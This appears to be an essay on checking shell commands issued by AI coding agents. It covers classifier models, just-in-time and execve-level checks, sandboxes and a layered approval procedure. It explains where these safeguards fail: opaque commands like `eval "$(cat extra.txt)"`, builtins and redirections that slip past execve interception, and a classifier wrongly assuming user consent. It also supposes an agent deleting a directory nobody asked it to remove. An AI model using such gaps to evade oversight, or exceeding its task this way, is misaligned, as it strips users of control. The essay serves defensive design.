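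The model's verdict is a judgement because nothing guarantees that it matches what the command will do. Its reliability is only a rate measured on examples. The model may also lack information it needs to judge the command. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the output of commands, because that output could contain text meant to mislead it. If the agent wrote `extra.txt` earlier in the session, the classifier can take the file's contents into account when it judges `eval "$(cat extra.txt)"`. If the file came with the project, the classifier has to judge the command without knowing what the file contains.

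A model can consider what the user wanted, which no analysis of bash can determine. However, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

The second model did well as a replacement for inattentive people. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so 110 got past both. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

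A harness can use a second model without weakening a sound check if the model can refuse commands but not approve them. The model then only reduces the number of commands that reach a person.

### Checking during execution

Some commands resist analysis only because a value isn't available yet. A just-in-time check waits until bash is about to run the command. PaSh-JIT does this to find commands that it can safely run in parallel. Kallas and colleagues argue that tools which work ahead of time must either give up on scripts with dynamic features or risk breaking them. Their tool works as follows:

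1. Before the script starts, PaSh-JIT replaces each command or pipeline that it might speed up with a call to its own code.
2. When the shell reaches such a call, PaSh-JIT saves the shell's state and tries to expand the words with the current values.
3. If it can expand them without side effects and finds a safe way to run the fragment in parallel, it prepares a faster version.
4. It restores the shell's state and runs the faster version, or the original if any of this failed.

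A permission check would have to change the last step and stop, whereas an optimiser can fall back on the original command because the user wanted to run it anyway.

By then, earlier commands have already run:

```
mv notes.txt old-notes.txt
$tool > notes.txt
```

Suppose the policy permits the first line, but the value of `tool` is a program the policy forbids. The check stops the second line before it runs, but the first line has already renamed `notes.txt` and no new file has replaced it. Nothing forbidden has happened, yet the project is in a state that nobody intended. Refusing the whole script in advance would have left the file unchanged.

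Expansion can run commands through substitutions such as `"$(date)"`. Kallas and colleagues avoid this by giving up on any expansion with side effects. In the bash version of PaSh, Sabar expands each word by passing it to `echo` in a subshell, which also runs any substitution inside the word. A permission check can't use this method unless it first checks the commands inside the substitution.

Sabar's version waits for values but still parses the whole script at the start. A just-in-time check for bash has to postpone parsing too.

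An experimental tool from OpenAI checks commands even later, using a modified version of bash that intercepts each `execve` call and asks a server whether to allow it. By then, bash has finished parsing, replacing aliases, looking up functions and expanding words, so the server can check the final argument vector. But bash doesn't call `execve` for a built-in command or a redirection, so `echo hi > notes.txt` writes a file without triggering the check. In `sort notes.txt > report.txt`, bash opens `report.txt` before it starts `sort`, so the file is emptied even if the server denies the call. The modified bash also can't intercept programs that another program, such as `make`, starts directly. OpenAI runs the modified bash inside a sandbox, which can limit what these unchecked operations do.

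### Confining the process

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running process and on every process it starts. These three commands show why the text doesn't matter, assuming that `extra.txt` contains `rmdir build`:

```
rmdir build
python3 -c 'import os; os.rmdir("build")'
eval "$(cat extra.txt)"
```

A parser would treat the three commands very differently, but each ends in the same request to the operating system to remove the directory `build`. All three fail if the sandbox makes the project read-only, and all three succeed if it makes the project writable and `build` is empty.

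For the same reason, a sandbox can't distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one. Suppose the user asked the agent to remove `build`, and the agent also removes `drafts`, an empty directory the user meant to fill later. Both deletion requests target directories inside the writable project, and neither includes the user's instructions. Li notes that Codex's workspace-write setting permits ordinary writes in the workspace. A sandbox can protect particular paths, but someone has to list them in advance, as Codex's does by keeping the `.git` directory read-only. Version control can restore a deleted file only if the user had saved it there.

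A sandbox can make up for a weak prediction. Let B be the set of effects that the sandbox permits. If it works correctly, then:

```
Effects(c, s)  ⊆  Predicted(c) ∩ B
```

The intersection (∩) of two sets contains only what is in both. If the checker can predict only that a command may do anything, the right side is B. The harness can therefore run any command, however opaque, if the policy permits everything in B.

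This works only if approving a command doesn't remove the sandbox. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the two as independent layers in VS Code, so an enabled sandbox still restricts terminal commands when the user has turned off all prompts. Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", partly because its parsers may miss some subcommands. In Codex, by contrast, a command that matches an "allow" rule runs outside the sandbox. A mistaken approval is more dangerous there because the sandbox no longer limits what the command can do.

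Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Installing a package may fail until someone permits a connection to the right server. A blocked request can also stop a script halfway, with the same consequences as a refusal during execution.

### A decision procedure

These responses work best in combination, with the cheap and reliable ones first:

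1. If any part that the checker can parse matches a deny rule, refuse the command and give the reason.
2. If the policy permits everything in the prediction, run the command.
3. If the policy permits everything that one of the available sandbox settings permits, run the command with that setting.
4. Otherwise, return the command to the agent with the reason, up to a fixed number of times.
5. If that fails, ask a person and point out the part that the checker couldn't analyse. If nobody is available, refuse.

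Suppose the policy lets the agent read the project and the system's programs and write `report.txt`, but make no other changes. The harness has two sandbox settings, one with the project read-only and one with it writable. Both block the network and all other files. The agent sends four commands:

| Command | Where the procedure ends | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `wc -l notes.txt > report.txt` | step 2 | runs |
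| `python3 count.py` | step 3 | runs with the project read-only |
| `eval "$(cat extra.txt)" > report.txt` | step 4 | the agent rewrites it |
| `./make-report` | step 5 | a person decides |

The first command stays within the policy on every run. The checker can't determine what the second will do, but `count.py` only counts lines and prints the total, so it works in the read-only sandbox. If it tried to change a file, the attempt would fail.

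The third command needs to write `report.txt`, so it can't run in the read-only setting, and the writable setting would let the unknown code change anything in the project. The harness returns the command to the agent with a message that `eval` would run text from a file. The agent reads the file with `cat extra.txt`, finds `echo done`, and sends `echo done > report.txt`, which passes at step 2.

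The fourth command starts `./make-report`, a program that belongs to the project. The harness first runs it with the project read-only, and the program fails because it can't write its report. The agent has no simpler command that does the same work, so the harness asks the user whether the program may run with the project writable. A third sandbox setting, which would run the program on a temporary copy of the project and bring back only `report.txt`, would make the question unnecessary.
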